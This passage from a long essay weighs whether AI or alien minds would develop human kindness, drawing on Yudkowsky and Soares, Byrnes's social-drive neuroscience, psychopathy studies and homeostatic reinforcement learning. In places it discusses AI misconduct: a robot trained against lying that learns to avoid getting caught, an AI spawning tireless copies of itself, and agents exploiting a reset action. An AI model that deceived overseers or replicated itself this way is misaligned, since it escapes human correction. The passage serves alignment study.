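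Soares doubted that humans are kind in the relevant sense. He suspected that if people could help a primitive alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. Christiano replied that if the aliens hated the help, most people would try something else. Another commenter loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. The exchange persuaded Soares that there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI with the wrong goals would keep people alive, though it might change them into something it preferred.

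### Empathy as a by-product

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more specific reason to think that kindness is contingent in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Our ancestors needed to predict who would stand by them and who would betray them. Brains are very hard to predict, but each ancestor had a brain much like everyone else's, so they could predict what a neighbour would do by imagining being that neighbour. This imagining was not fully separate from their own feelings, so they winced when they saw someone drop a rock on his toe. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a guess and say the true story is probably more complicated.

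An earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), explains why natural selection might have kept the tendency to wince at another's pain. It distinguishes empathy, which is predicting others by using one's own mind, from sympathy, which is hurting when they hurt. Vampire bats share blood with other members of their colony, but an urge to share food helps a friend only when the friend is hungry. An animal that feels bad whenever its friend feels bad has a reason to help with almost anything. Natural selection could in theory have produced an abstract desire for relatives to get what they want, but the brain would have needed a definition of wanting. Sympathy required only a small change to the machinery for empathy, which already existed.

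An artificial network trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that improve the network's performance, doesn't begin with a humanlike brain. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it can't learn that stubbed toes hurt by imagining stubbing its own, because it has no toes and no pain signals. It has to learn about people as something unlike itself. It could also keep its model of a person separate from whatever guides its own choices. *Sympathetic Minds* describes a paperclip maker that smiles because people help those who smile at them, without feeling anything that corresponds to the smile.

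Darwin knew of a similar theory, which he attributed to Adam Smith and Alexander Bain. It held that seeing someone hungry or cold revives our memories of hunger or cold, and that we help to relieve our own discomfort. Darwin objected that we feel far more for someone we love than for a stranger, although seeing either of them suffer should revive the same memories. The modern account has the same difficulty if it reduces sympathy to a wince. Something must also strengthen the feeling for friends and weaken it for enemies. Darwin thought that natural selection had increased sympathy because communities with many sympathetic members raised the most offspring. If he was right, sympathy spread because of selection, even though it may have begun as an accident, and other social species could acquire it under similar pressure. Yudkowsky himself says that a significant fraction of intelligent aliens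 might have it.

Others think that minds without human brains would probably also go from predicting others to caring about them. Sotala argues in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* that following instructions well requires simulating people, and that a machine able to simulate what people want already has most of what it needs to want it for them. The essay *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* suggests that a selfish learner could come to find another's good fortune rewarding simply because its brain represents itself and the other similarly. The shard theory reviewer also expected artificial networks to use the same parts to model themselves and others, since training tends to find easy shortcuts.

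Sotala's "most" leaves out the disputed step, which is from simulating people to caring about them. A confidence trickster simulates people very well and uses the results against them. How easy that step is probably depends on how similar the learner is to those around it. A robot that lived among identical robots could predict them by imagining itself in their place, as our ancestors did with one another, while a robot that lived among people would have to learn about pain by observing them.

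### Aliens that count cousins

Some evolved species might never have taken the human shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens that became good at mathematics before they began living in large groups. Evolution might then have given them precise instincts about kinship, so that they felt differently about relatives who shared 50% of their ancestry and those who shared 12.5%. Such an alien might give up one meal so that a sibling could have more than two meals, or a cousin more than eight. It would do nothing for a stranger unless they had a deal. In humans, feelings for family, friends and lovers blurred together into a general goodwill that can extend to anyone.

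Intelligent ants might cooperate without any general feeling for allies, because ant workers are much more closely related to their queen than the members of a similarly large human organisation are to one another.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare kindness to the blood in an arm. Someone who had seen only living arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and blood vessels, but metal and electricity do the same work. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that a job can be done in only one way, but it doesn't show that caring about others is like blood rather than like a joint, which any arm needs to bend. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), replying to critics who say the three men's work will destroy the world, complain that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have an obvious interest in the matter, but their criticism is fair about the arm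 and the aliens. It applies less to the account of empathy, which describes a mechanism that researchers could look for.

### The part played by religion and culture

Even with human brains, people might not have come to care about everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Christianity played an important part in ending most slavery, because Christians believed that God made all human beings and that they had equal standing in heaven. The same belief may have helped Christianity spread, because Christians who cared about the souls of distant foreigners sent missionaries to convert them, by persuasion or by force. If so, concern for everyone spread partly because it was attached to a religion that was good at winning converts.

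People who hold this view would like to think that humans would have arrived at universal concern by some other route, but they doubt it. Many early societies showed little concern for outsiders, and we don't yet know whether a society can keep its universal concern for a century or two after it loses the religion that supported it. Aliens would also have responded differently to each event in human history, and the effects on their later history would have accumulated.

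We can learn from a single history how people came to oppose slavery, but not how many other routes could have led them there. Buddhists and Stoics taught concern for all people, or for all creatures that can suffer, before Christianity existed, which suggests that the idea does not depend on one religion. Its political success may be more fragile, since those teachings did not end slavery in the ancient world. But all these traditions began among humans, who already had the capacity for sympathy that a religion could extend.

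### Whether kindness would survive reflection

Soares thinks that even if training made an artificial mind somewhat kind, it could lose its kindness when it tried to resolve conflicts among its values. It might be kind when thinking about particular people but reach ruthless conclusions when reasoning generally about game theory. If it trusted the general reasoning more, it might replace its kindness with something that won allies equally well. Or it might notice that it felt kindly only towards people smiling into its camera. A person who noticed the same thing about themselves might try to care about distant people too, but the machine might conclude that the feeling was a mistake.

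Soares gives a human example to show that the stronger motive doesn't always win. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but feel a slight doubt about it, and after enough thought give it up. Here reflection makes the person kinder, so while the example supports the claim that small differences in how minds reflect can have large effects, it gives no reason to think that kindness usually loses.

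A mind that already cares about others also has a reason to protect that concern. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, replying to Oliver Habryka, argued that agents won't change themselves in ways they can see would horrify them, so an AI with any kindness would try to remain recognisably kind. Habryka answered that the AI's reflection might horrify us without horrifying the AI. He compared it with people who decide after much thought that only pleasure matters. They are content with that conclusion, but the reasoning that led to it appals him.

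The commenter's reply works best for changes that a mind can foresee. A mind that changes in many small steps could approve of each one and still end up with values it would have rejected at the start. The shard theory reviewer suggested that the greatest danger comes early, when a mind has begun to value kindness but does not yet endorse it on reflection. As Street's argument implies, a mind has to judge its values by its other values, so whether it comes to endorse kindness depends largely on what else it cares about by then.

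### From possible minds to likely ones

These arguments make a strong case that many social minds are possible, including some that cooperate without caring about one another. But the conclusion that most of the minds likely to exist would lack kindness depends mainly on a further premise, that the processes that produce other minds seldom meet the conditions for kindness. Counting possible minds can't establish this premise, just as counting possible genomes can't establish how often flight will evolve.

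Yudkowsky and Soares are much less certain of the premise for aliens than for AI. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us, and they think such concern is far more likely to develop in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI. Aliens that evolved in groups would have faced some of the same problems as our ancestors, whereas an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text would have developed very differently.

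In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) rejects the premise for AI as well. He expects real minds to occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds. According to a reader's summary, he expects artificial minds to fall near human ones because they learn by similar processes and largely from human writing.

Learning from human writing could well make a machine kind, but this would be closer to what Bostrom calls inheritance than to convergence. The machine's kindness would have come from people, so we would learn little from it about a mind that had never encountered them. A similarity between how machines and humans learn would be better evidence for convergence, because a mind could learn that way without any contact with humans. But leopards presumably learn in much the same way as dogs, without becoming as sociable.

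## The view that social values need inborn social drives

Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and now works on AI safety, argues that two animals could learn in the same way and still want different things because they find different things rewarding. On his view, people learn nearly everything they know, but they can't learn what to want in the first place. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the book-length version of his argument, traces every human desire, including the desires for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to an inborn reward function.

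### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into a steering part and a learning part. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, houses the innate drives, and experience changes its circuits relatively little. It produces the rewards that train the learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum and starts out with almost no knowledge. The learning part builds a picture of the world, makes plans and predicts how they will turn out. An Asterisk article on Byrnes's work uses this division to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to deceive one another, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

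Byrnes distinguishes inborn drives from learned desires. A concept formed by the learning part becomes a desire when it is active just before a reward, and it then seems good as an end in itself. His essay *Social drives 1* gives world peace and a nap as examples. Byrnes agrees with the four-step account that people learn their values, but he disagrees about which rewards they learn from. He thinks some human drives respond directly to other people, not just to the food and safety that other people provide.

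Some evidence from mice is consistent with this view. Asterisk reports that Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Dozens of special-purpose circuits would need many cell types, whereas a general learner might need only a few, repeated many times. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has also identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and company attractive. This is good evidence that mammals can have an inborn drive for company, though wanting company is not the same as caring how one's companions feel.

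Byrnes argues that a good upbringing can't replace the drives. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* points to people who have raised wolves or chimpanzees from birth with affection and firm rules, sometimes with gruesome results. But a chimpanzee also differs from a child in how much it can learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the drives. Byrnes's other example avoids this problem. A brewer and her yeast benefit each other for years, and she learns exactly what the yeast needs, but she doesn't come to love it. A defender of the four-step account could answer that a friend supplies many things, not just one as yeast does with beer.

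Byrnes argues that evolution gave people a drive to care about their friends, rather than leaving them to work out that friends are useful, because people are poor planners. Those who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know that injuries will harm them later. People who merely calculated that friends were useful might neglect them in the same way. A much better planner could get the benefits of friendship without the drive, by acting like a friend whenever that was useful. If Byrnes is right, greater intelligence makes it less necessary to care about others in order to get their help.

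### How an inborn circuit could respond to a friend's feelings

Because the cortex forms its concepts from scratch, no inborn circuit could contain the concept of a scientist, yet someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel ashamed. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a solution, which works roughly like this:

1. Inborn detectors respond to simple signs of a person, such as a face or a voice, and switch on a signal that a person is there.
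2. Other circuits learn which thoughts tend to accompany that signal, and begin to switch it on themselves. Thinking about an absent friend is then enough.
3. The signal briefly reduces attention to one's own bodily feelings. For a fraction of a second, any feeling that the cortex represents is likely to be one it associates with the other person.
4. The brain has already learned, from its owner's own experiences, which patterns in the cortex go with pleasure and displeasure. If the pattern for displeasure appears while the signal is on, the steering part registers that somebody else seems unhappy.
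5. A further circuit turns this into reward or punishment.

The result of the last step depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes presents the circuit as a diagram, but a formula gives the main idea:

reward = f × a × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1. The factor f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the observer's momentary physical arousal, which rises when an encounter feels important. Suppose a man sees both his neighbour and his boss as friends, so that f = 1 for each, but a is 1 with the neighbour and 3 with the boss. If both are thoroughly displeased (p = −1), he gets a reward of −1 from the neighbour's displeasure and −3 from the boss's. If he comes to see the neighbour as an enemy, f becomes −1, and the neighbour's displeasure gives him a reward of 1.

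Byrnes uses a spider to explain why a thought alone must be able to produce reward or punishment. The genome can build a circuit that detects a large spider by sight and makes seeing it unpleasant, but it can't build one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa. If only the sight were unpleasant, a person could feel better by closing their eyes. They might fear hidden spiders for a while, because hidden spiders resemble visible ones, but they would soon learn that the unpleasantness stopped when the spider was out of sight. To keep them wary, the thought of the hidden spider must itself be punishing. Similarly, news of a distant friend's illness hurts even though there is nothing to see, and someone can feel sudden pleasure on realising that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

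Songbirds show that a reward can depend on a comparison made inside the brain. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Some of its dopamine neurons, which carry signals about reward, respond to how closely each note matches the memory. This makes step 2 more plausible but doesn't show that human sympathy works the same way.

Byrnes is confident about the division between learning and steering, the detectors, and the circuits that learn to predict them. He is less sure how the brain distinguishes other people's feelings from its own, and he calls the particular social circuits speculative. Nobody has identified the neurons that would signal a person's presence or mark someone as a friend or enemy. Byrnes guesses they are among the many small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that researchers have barely studied. One way to look for the neurons that would signal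 a person's presence is to find the brainstem's face detector and trace its connections.

### Sympathy, approval and their opposites

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts this circuit's rewards by whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
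|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

When a woman hears that a friend has recovered from an illness, sympathy reward makes the news pleasant. If the friend thanks her for bringing soup, approval reward makes the thanks pleasant. She may also enjoy hearing that a rival has lost his job (schadenfreude reward) and making him angry with her (provocation reward).

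The theory needs only one circuit to produce all four. The detectors respond especially strongly when somebody turns to face the observer, makes eye contact or says hello, and at such moments that person is usually thinking about the observer. Many of the rewards therefore come when a friend is pleased or displeased with the observer in particular, so the observer learns to want to be liked. People could differ in how much they want to be liked compared with how much they want their friends to be happy. Someone who hardly reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact would care more about being liked. Byrnes predicts that people with generally low arousal will tend to show this pattern, but he hasn't tested the prediction.

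Sympathy reward doesn't always lead to kindness. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant, a person can feel better by helping the friend, but also by looking away, deciding the friend is fine, or coming to see the friend as an enemy. Strong sympathy could even lead someone to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents this, because people care what their friends would think of them.

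### How approval could produce norms

Approval reward gives people a reason to follow norms, since their friends and the people they admire tend to be pleased when others do what they consider right. Whose approval matters depends on the person. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and often ignore the norms of forty-year-olds. The drive doesn't determine what the norms are, so one group may admire honesty, another ruthlessness, and another baggy jeans.

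People also follow norms when they are alone. Byrnes explains this by the same mechanism that makes hidden spiders frightening. Imagining a friend's approval produces a faint version of the reward of real approval, and people feel this as pride. He suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. In the four-step account, fitting in comes to feel good because it has brought other benefits, but in Byrnes's theory approval is rewarding from the start, so a child could learn to enjoy fitting in even if it had never brought her anything else.

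A reader objected that this explains why people follow norms but not why they began to enforce them. If nobody has ever punished a liar, someone who admires honest people has no reason to think that punishing a liar would make her look honest, so she expects no approval for it and doesn't do it. If everyone reasons like this, nobody ever sees an example to learn from. The reader agreed that sympathy for victims could lead people to start punishing harmful acts, but pointed out that people also punish harmless ones, such as dressing unfashionably.

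Byrnes replied with a two-step model. The first step starts with a conflict that doesn't involve norms. One sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. The second sister's pleading makes the first sister's evening worse, so the first sister begins to see her as an enemy, gets angry and punishes her. After many such quarrels, everyone learns that people get angry at anyone who does something they dislike.

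In the second step, people use this pattern to send a message. If a girl admires an older student who likes baggy jeans, she can show that she likes baggy jeans too by mocking someone in tight ones. The older student will infer what the girl likes from what makes her angry, and the girl enjoys the approval she expects. This works as well for honesty as for jeans, so the model also covers harmless offences. The reader found the model plausible, provided it can explain how someone comes to count as an enemy. The first step depends on that explanation, and Byrnes admits he hasn't worked it out in detail.

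### What people with psychopathic traits know and want

Byrnes's main human evidence comes from people who seem to have very weak sympathy and approval rewards. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, he argues that high-functioning sociopaths show that something can learn as a brain does without any inherent motivation towards compassion or friendship. He suggests that their physical arousal is unusually low, which would make *a* small in the formula above and shrink every social reward. The psychologist Martha Stout observed that sociopaths often appeal for pity. Byrnes's explanation is that most people dislike being seen as pitiful, but someone with little approval reward can use pity as a tool without that discomfort.

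Researchers usually study psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness, boldness and poor self-control, and measure it by interview or questionnaire. Some studies test whether people with these traits know the norms they break. *Psychopaths and blame* describes a task in which people say whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission but that hitting wouldn't. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten others, and found that the psychopathic group often failed to draw this distinction. They tended to say that every act would still be wrong, which is a strange mistake for people who don't grasp morality. They may have been trying to make a good impression.

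In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a version of the test that made this strategy useless, because the prisoners had to divide a list of acts between the two categories. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they performed, although some component scores did. This larger study makes it doubtful that psychopathic people generally can't tell moral rules from other rules.

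People with psychopathic traits may judge acts as others do but choose differently. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 students dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save several. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do the harmful act, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits the idea that they knew the norm but cared less about it. But the students were answering hypothetical questions, and being willing to sacrifice one person to save several isn't selfishness.

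Other results suggest that people high in psychopathy also differ in their understanding of society's standards. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differed only in their grasp of society's standards, psychopathy should have had much the same relation to both sets of answers. If they differed only in their own standards, it should have been related only to the answers about personal views. The findings suggest that they differ in both.

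*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports three studies of people from the general community. Psychopathic traits had a clear effect on judgements about frightening others but little effect on judgements about physically hurting them. The paper discusses a prominent theory that psychopathic people don't learn to avoid causing distress because other people's distress doesn't affect them normally. This theory is close to Byrnes's view, since the ability to learn is intact but one of the signals needed for learning is weak.

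An older finding makes it harder to say that the weak signal is specifically social. In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken had people learn a maze of levers in which some of the wrong levers gave an electric shock. The most clearly psychopathic participants learned the maze about as well as others but were worse at avoiding the shocks. Electric shocks aren't social, so these participants may respond weakly to threats of every kind. Byrnes favors the view that low arousal weakens social rewards but leaves most other drives, such as hunger, at normal strength. He also considers that arousal might amplify everything good or bad, which would fit Lykken's result better. In that case, psychopathy would be weaker evidence about inborn drives aimed at other people.

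Twin studies suggest that differences in callousness are at least partly inborn. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues examined teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins and estimated that genes explained about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the average. Genes could produce that difference by affecting drives, attention or learning.

Differences in attention could plausibly explain why psychopathic people show less sympathy. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched films of hands touching each other lovingly or painfully. In the psychopathic group, the films produced less activity in brain regions that were active when participants experienced such touches themselves. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt,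 most of the difference between the groups disappeared. Psychopathic people may therefore be able to sympathize but usually not do it. This is compatible with Byrnes's theory, since the circuit can't respond to someone whose feelings get no attention, but it is also compatible with theories that have no special circuit.

The clinical research supports Byrnes's claim that someone can know a norm well and care little about it. The evidence fits a difference in motivation better than a simple failure to learn the rules, but it doesn't yet show whether the cause is weak social drives, weak fear or unusual attention.

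### Minds with and without the drives

If Byrnes is right, a mind without these drives could learn every norm of the people around it and predict who would be offended by what, but it would follow the norms only as a means to its other goals. Suppose a robot's designers punish it whenever they catch it lying. They can't punish the lies they miss, so the robot learns to avoid getting caught. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that this is the normal result when a capable planner learns from reward, unless somebody designs the reward to prevent it. Byrnes makes an exception for AI systems that get their abilities mainly by imitating people, because most people aren't ruthless.

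A designer might instead try to give an artificial mind something like sympathy and approval reward, and leave out the two rewards that depend on having enemies. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that a mind with sympathy reward alone might want to put everyone on a heroin drip, since that would make them feel good. He suggests that approval reward could add pride, respect for what people actually want, and an attachment to honesty or other norms.

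He thinks pride in honesty could arise in two ways. A mind might admire people who value honesty and want to be like them. Or it might begin with a strong dislike of confusion, come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in doing the same. Any capable learner has a reason to avoid confusion, so the second route starts from something that very different minds would share. But that route still needs approval reward to turn a liking for clear thinking into pride in telling others the truth.

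Such a mind could still differ from people in important ways. Its detectors might respond to teddy bears, or fail to respond to some human beings. Humans disagree about whether to care about flies, even though they presumably have much the same detectors. The mind would also probably grow up without a human body or a human community, and Byrnes warns that the same drives might then lead to different values.

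Byrnes's view allows that evolved species could come to share similar social values. In the simulations by McAvoy and colleagues, selection sometimes favoured learners that took account of a partner's payoff, but that concern was built into their learning rule. Natural selection could likewise give an alien species a drive to care about its companions, if caring helped its ancestors survive. An alien born without the drive might grow up among the same companions and learn only how to get what it wanted from them.

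## Which human values depend on the body and the environment

Zarncke traced the specifically human part of human values to the body's needs and the environment. If he is right, two minds that learn in the same way will value different things if their needs or environments differ. How much their values differ depends on how a need turns into a reward.

### How a need becomes a reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give an exact answer. The body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar. They call the body's overall distance from its set points the drive, D:

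D = (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the gaps between each quantity and its set point, while n and m are constants that evolution could have set differently. Reward is the fall in the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a shepherd has two needs, food and warmth. Let n be 4 and m be 2, so that D = √(h⁴ + c⁴), where h is how hungry he is and c is how cold. A bowl of lukewarm stew lowers h by 1 and leaves c alone. Its worth to him depends on the state he is in:

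| The shepherd's state | h | c | Reward from one bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hungry, warm | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Slightly hungry, warm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full, warm | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Very hungry, very cold | 4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Slightly hungry, very cold | 1 | 4 | 0.03 |

When he is full, the stew pushes him past his set point, so it acts as a punishment. In the last case, stew is worth little to him, but a fire that lowered c by 1 would be worth about 7.

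If the constants n and m were both 1, a bowl of food would be worth 1 to anybody at least one bowl short, however hungry they were. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n greater than m, and m greater than 1, which fits how animals behave. When researchers keep raising the number of lever presses needed to earn a food reward, hungrier rats hold out longer before giving up. Animals short of calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus, and hunger reduces interest in sex.

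Keramati and Gutkin also prove that a learner which maximises this reward, and gives less weight to later rewards, will keep its body as close to its set points as it can. Without this discount, the reward lost when the drive rises would equal the reward gained when it later falls, so starving for a week and then feasting would earn as much as eating every day.

Because digestion is slow, the brain seems to estimate a meal's value to the body from taste and smell. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a key that put water in their mouths but not one that put it directly into their stomachs. Such estimates can be wrong. Saccharin tastes sweet but doesn't relieve hunger, and very tasty food can keep people eating after they have had enough. A fondness for cake therefore depends on both the body's need for energy and the way the tongue recognises it. An alien that used sugar for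 energy but detected it differently might not enjoy cake.

The appetite for salt depends on both need and taste. Homeostatic reinforcement theory would predict the behavior in Sotala's example of the rats that suddenly wanted salt, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to the dopamine signals behind that appetite. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where Does Value Come From?*, discuss a broader proposal that animals track where they are and where they want to be on several scales of value and try to close the gaps.

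### Wants that can be satisfied

A learner with bodily needs wants many things in turn, because satisfying one need makes the others more pressing. Roland Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, contrasts such a learner with a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink, and too much food is bad even for someone who cares only about being well fed. A machine that wanted about a hundred paperclips could make them and stop, but the maximiser has no stopping point and so no reason to rest or seek variety.

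Combining several goals doesn't by itself solve this. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that designers usually add the goals together with fixed weights, and one goal then often dominates. A shepherd who scored his life by adding bowls of stew to hours of warmth could make up for freezing by eating more stew. The drive formula prevents this by making the largest gap count most.

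Satiable needs also make it easier to be generous. A bowl of food is worth −1 to a full shepherd and 7 to his starving neighbour, so the shepherd loses nothing by giving it away. A paperclip maximiser values its millionth paperclip as much as its first, so giving one away is the same loss however many it has.

Still, an agent with bounded wants may do unbounded things to secure them. A commenter on Pihlakas's essay imagined an AI that wants exactly a hundred paperclips in a bin and dislikes effort. It could easily make a copy of itself that doesn't mind effort, and the copy would work tirelessly to make the hundred paperclips ever more secure. Pihlakas agreed that something like this could happen, but said an agent with many needs would also care about how the copy affected its other needs. The objection works because the AI's desire for certainty has no set point, even though its desire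 for paperclips does. People can act the same way when they hoard food against a famine that may never come.

An agent also has to be unable to switch off its needs. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained software agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents were also rewarded for satisfying three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. They learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when Metoyer added an action that reset the needs to zero. Using the reset once or twice and then finishing the task would have earned the most reward, but the agents never learned to do so. With a small penalty for each reset, they learned the task in every run. Some drugs give people something close to such a reset, but people mostly have to grow, catch or buy food to stop being hungry. Much of what they value in farming,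 cooking and trade may depend on their being unable to switch hunger off.

A mind can also understand what "enough" means without wanting only enough. In 2025, Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose gave language models simple tasks that involved keeping quantities near a target. The models clearly understood the aim and often managed it for many steps, but then drifted into increasing a single quantity without limit.

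### Cheap generosity without generous agents

Low cost isn't enough to make an agent share. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents that each had to keep up their energy. Only one had access to food, and at every step it could eat or pass food to its partner. Passing carried a small risk, since its own energy might drop in the meantime. An agent with only its own needs hardly ever passed food, even if it could see that its partner was starving. It did so once the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

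D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

If it could also see the partner's state, it learned to pass food mainly when the partner needed it.

In that simulation the partner could never help in return, so the result doesn't count against the claim that agents learn to value those who help them. In another simulation, both agents could move, find food and feed each other, and an injured agent depended on its partner to survive. Again, only agents with linked needs helped. This is better evidence that having needs does not lead to caring about others, though each agent had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident at each step, so the agents had few opportunities to learn that help might be repaid.

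Bodies can also make it easier to tell what others need. Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same fixed link between internal state and outward expression, much as people share facial expressions. The agent with the food learned to read its own expressions, then used that knowledge to read its partner's. This works only if the two bodies express hunger in the same way.

### What the surroundings add

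The same body can give rise to different norms in different places. Suppose a hunter wakes each day with h = 4 and is never cold. He has an even chance of making a kill that lowers h by 4, and the meat won't keep until the next day. Alone, he gets a reward of 16 on half the days and nothing on the others, an average of 8. If N such hunters hunt separately and divide all the meat equally, the average reward for each is

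12 − 4/N

When two hunters share their meat, the average benefit to each is 10. It rises to 11.6 with ten hunters and 11.96 with a hundred. The amount of meat per hunter stays the same, but sharing among more hunters makes each one's supply steadier. They benefit from this because going without hurts more than a double portion helps.

Most of the benefit of sharing food comes from the first few partners. A band of ten gets nearly all of it, and in a band of a hundred it would be harder to notice someone who always ate and never hunted. Foragers who could each count on finding half as much food every day would average 12 without sharing. Hunters who could store meat would also have less reason to share. An agent that valued every unit of food equally would gain nothing from sharing, however uncertain the hunting was.

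A norm of sharing food may depend on bodies that can be full, food that comes irregularly, and a group small enough to notice cheaters. None of these conditions is unique to humans. However, the calculation supports sharing only as a means to an end, and it assumes that lucky hunters keep the agreement to share.

### Values shared with other mammals

The body influences human values through the emotions of mammals as well as through hunger and cold. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) informally divides human values into what people share with other mammals, what human intelligence adds, and what several thousand years of social and cultural history have added. It suggests that the mammalian part could give an AI system a rough initial idea of what people want, which the system would then correct by observing people.

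The division also helps to predict what other minds might lack. An otter that evolved human intelligence would still have mammalian attachments but no human history. It would be unlikely to invent human customs itself, but it could learn them, as a child learns her family's rules about preparing food without living through the events that produced them. Sarma and Hay note that norms may also lapse when conditions change, as when a family escapes a war and no longer needs the habits that kept it alive.

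For the mammalian part they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described seven emotional systems deep in the brain and wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words:

- SEEKING drives exploration and the search for food and other resources.
- RAGE drives attacks on a threat or rival.
- FEAR makes an animal freeze or flee.
- LUST drives courtship and mating.
- CARE is tenderness, especially towards offspring.
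- PANIC/GRIEF is the distress of separation from a carer or companion.
- PLAY drives the rough-and-tumble through which young animals bond and learn.

*Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) gives several kinds of evidence. Electrical stimulation of the same deep brain regions produces similar emotional behaviour in rats, cats and primates. Animals will work to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off, and people report comparable feelings when surgeons stimulate the corresponding regions. Animals that lose their neocortex (the outer layer of the brain, which supports complex thought) early in life still play.

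Panksepp's early experiments show why behaviour alone can be misleading about whether an animal wants to end or prolong the state it is in. According to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, he found that stimulation could make a rat attack in two ways. The rat would work to stop the stimulation that made it attack another rat angrily, but would work to get more of the stimulation that made it quietly bite a mouse. Later research linked the quiet bite to SEEKING.

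Critics doubt that the seven systems are natural categories. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, acknowledge major controversies in the field and call for researchers to repeat its key experiments. They cite the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argues that people largely construct emotions from what they learn socially, and that much of the animal evidence comes from questionable interpretations of studies that may not generalise. If Barrett is right, grief is partly a concept that children learn to apply to their bodily states, and mammals have less in common than the seven systems suggest. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the view that there are only a few basic emotions. He classifies emotions by the reward or punishment involved, how it comes about and what the animal can do about it,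 which would allow for many more than seven.

Researchers also disagree about whether other animals experience their emotions. Panksepp concluded that all mammals do, while the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks that a "survival circuit" can make an animal flee without making it feel afraid. The answer matters a great deal for animal welfare but less for predicting values, since a value is something an agent steers towards, whether or not it feels anything.

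Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, compares behaviour and brain circuits across species and sets feelings aside. He finds the clearest similarities in defence and aggression, because nearly all animals face predators and rivals. Mating, parental care and play vary much more. This weakens the case that an alien would share our kinder emotions, since those vary more than fear and anger even among animals on Earth. Adolphs also doubts that the brain's general reward system, which Sarma and Hay link to SEEKING, is an emotion. He thinks it may be better described as a broad system for motivation and learning. If so, something like it could be useful to any learner.

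### Kinship and exact copies

Loyalty to family has a fairly precise evolutionary explanation. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself:

rB > C

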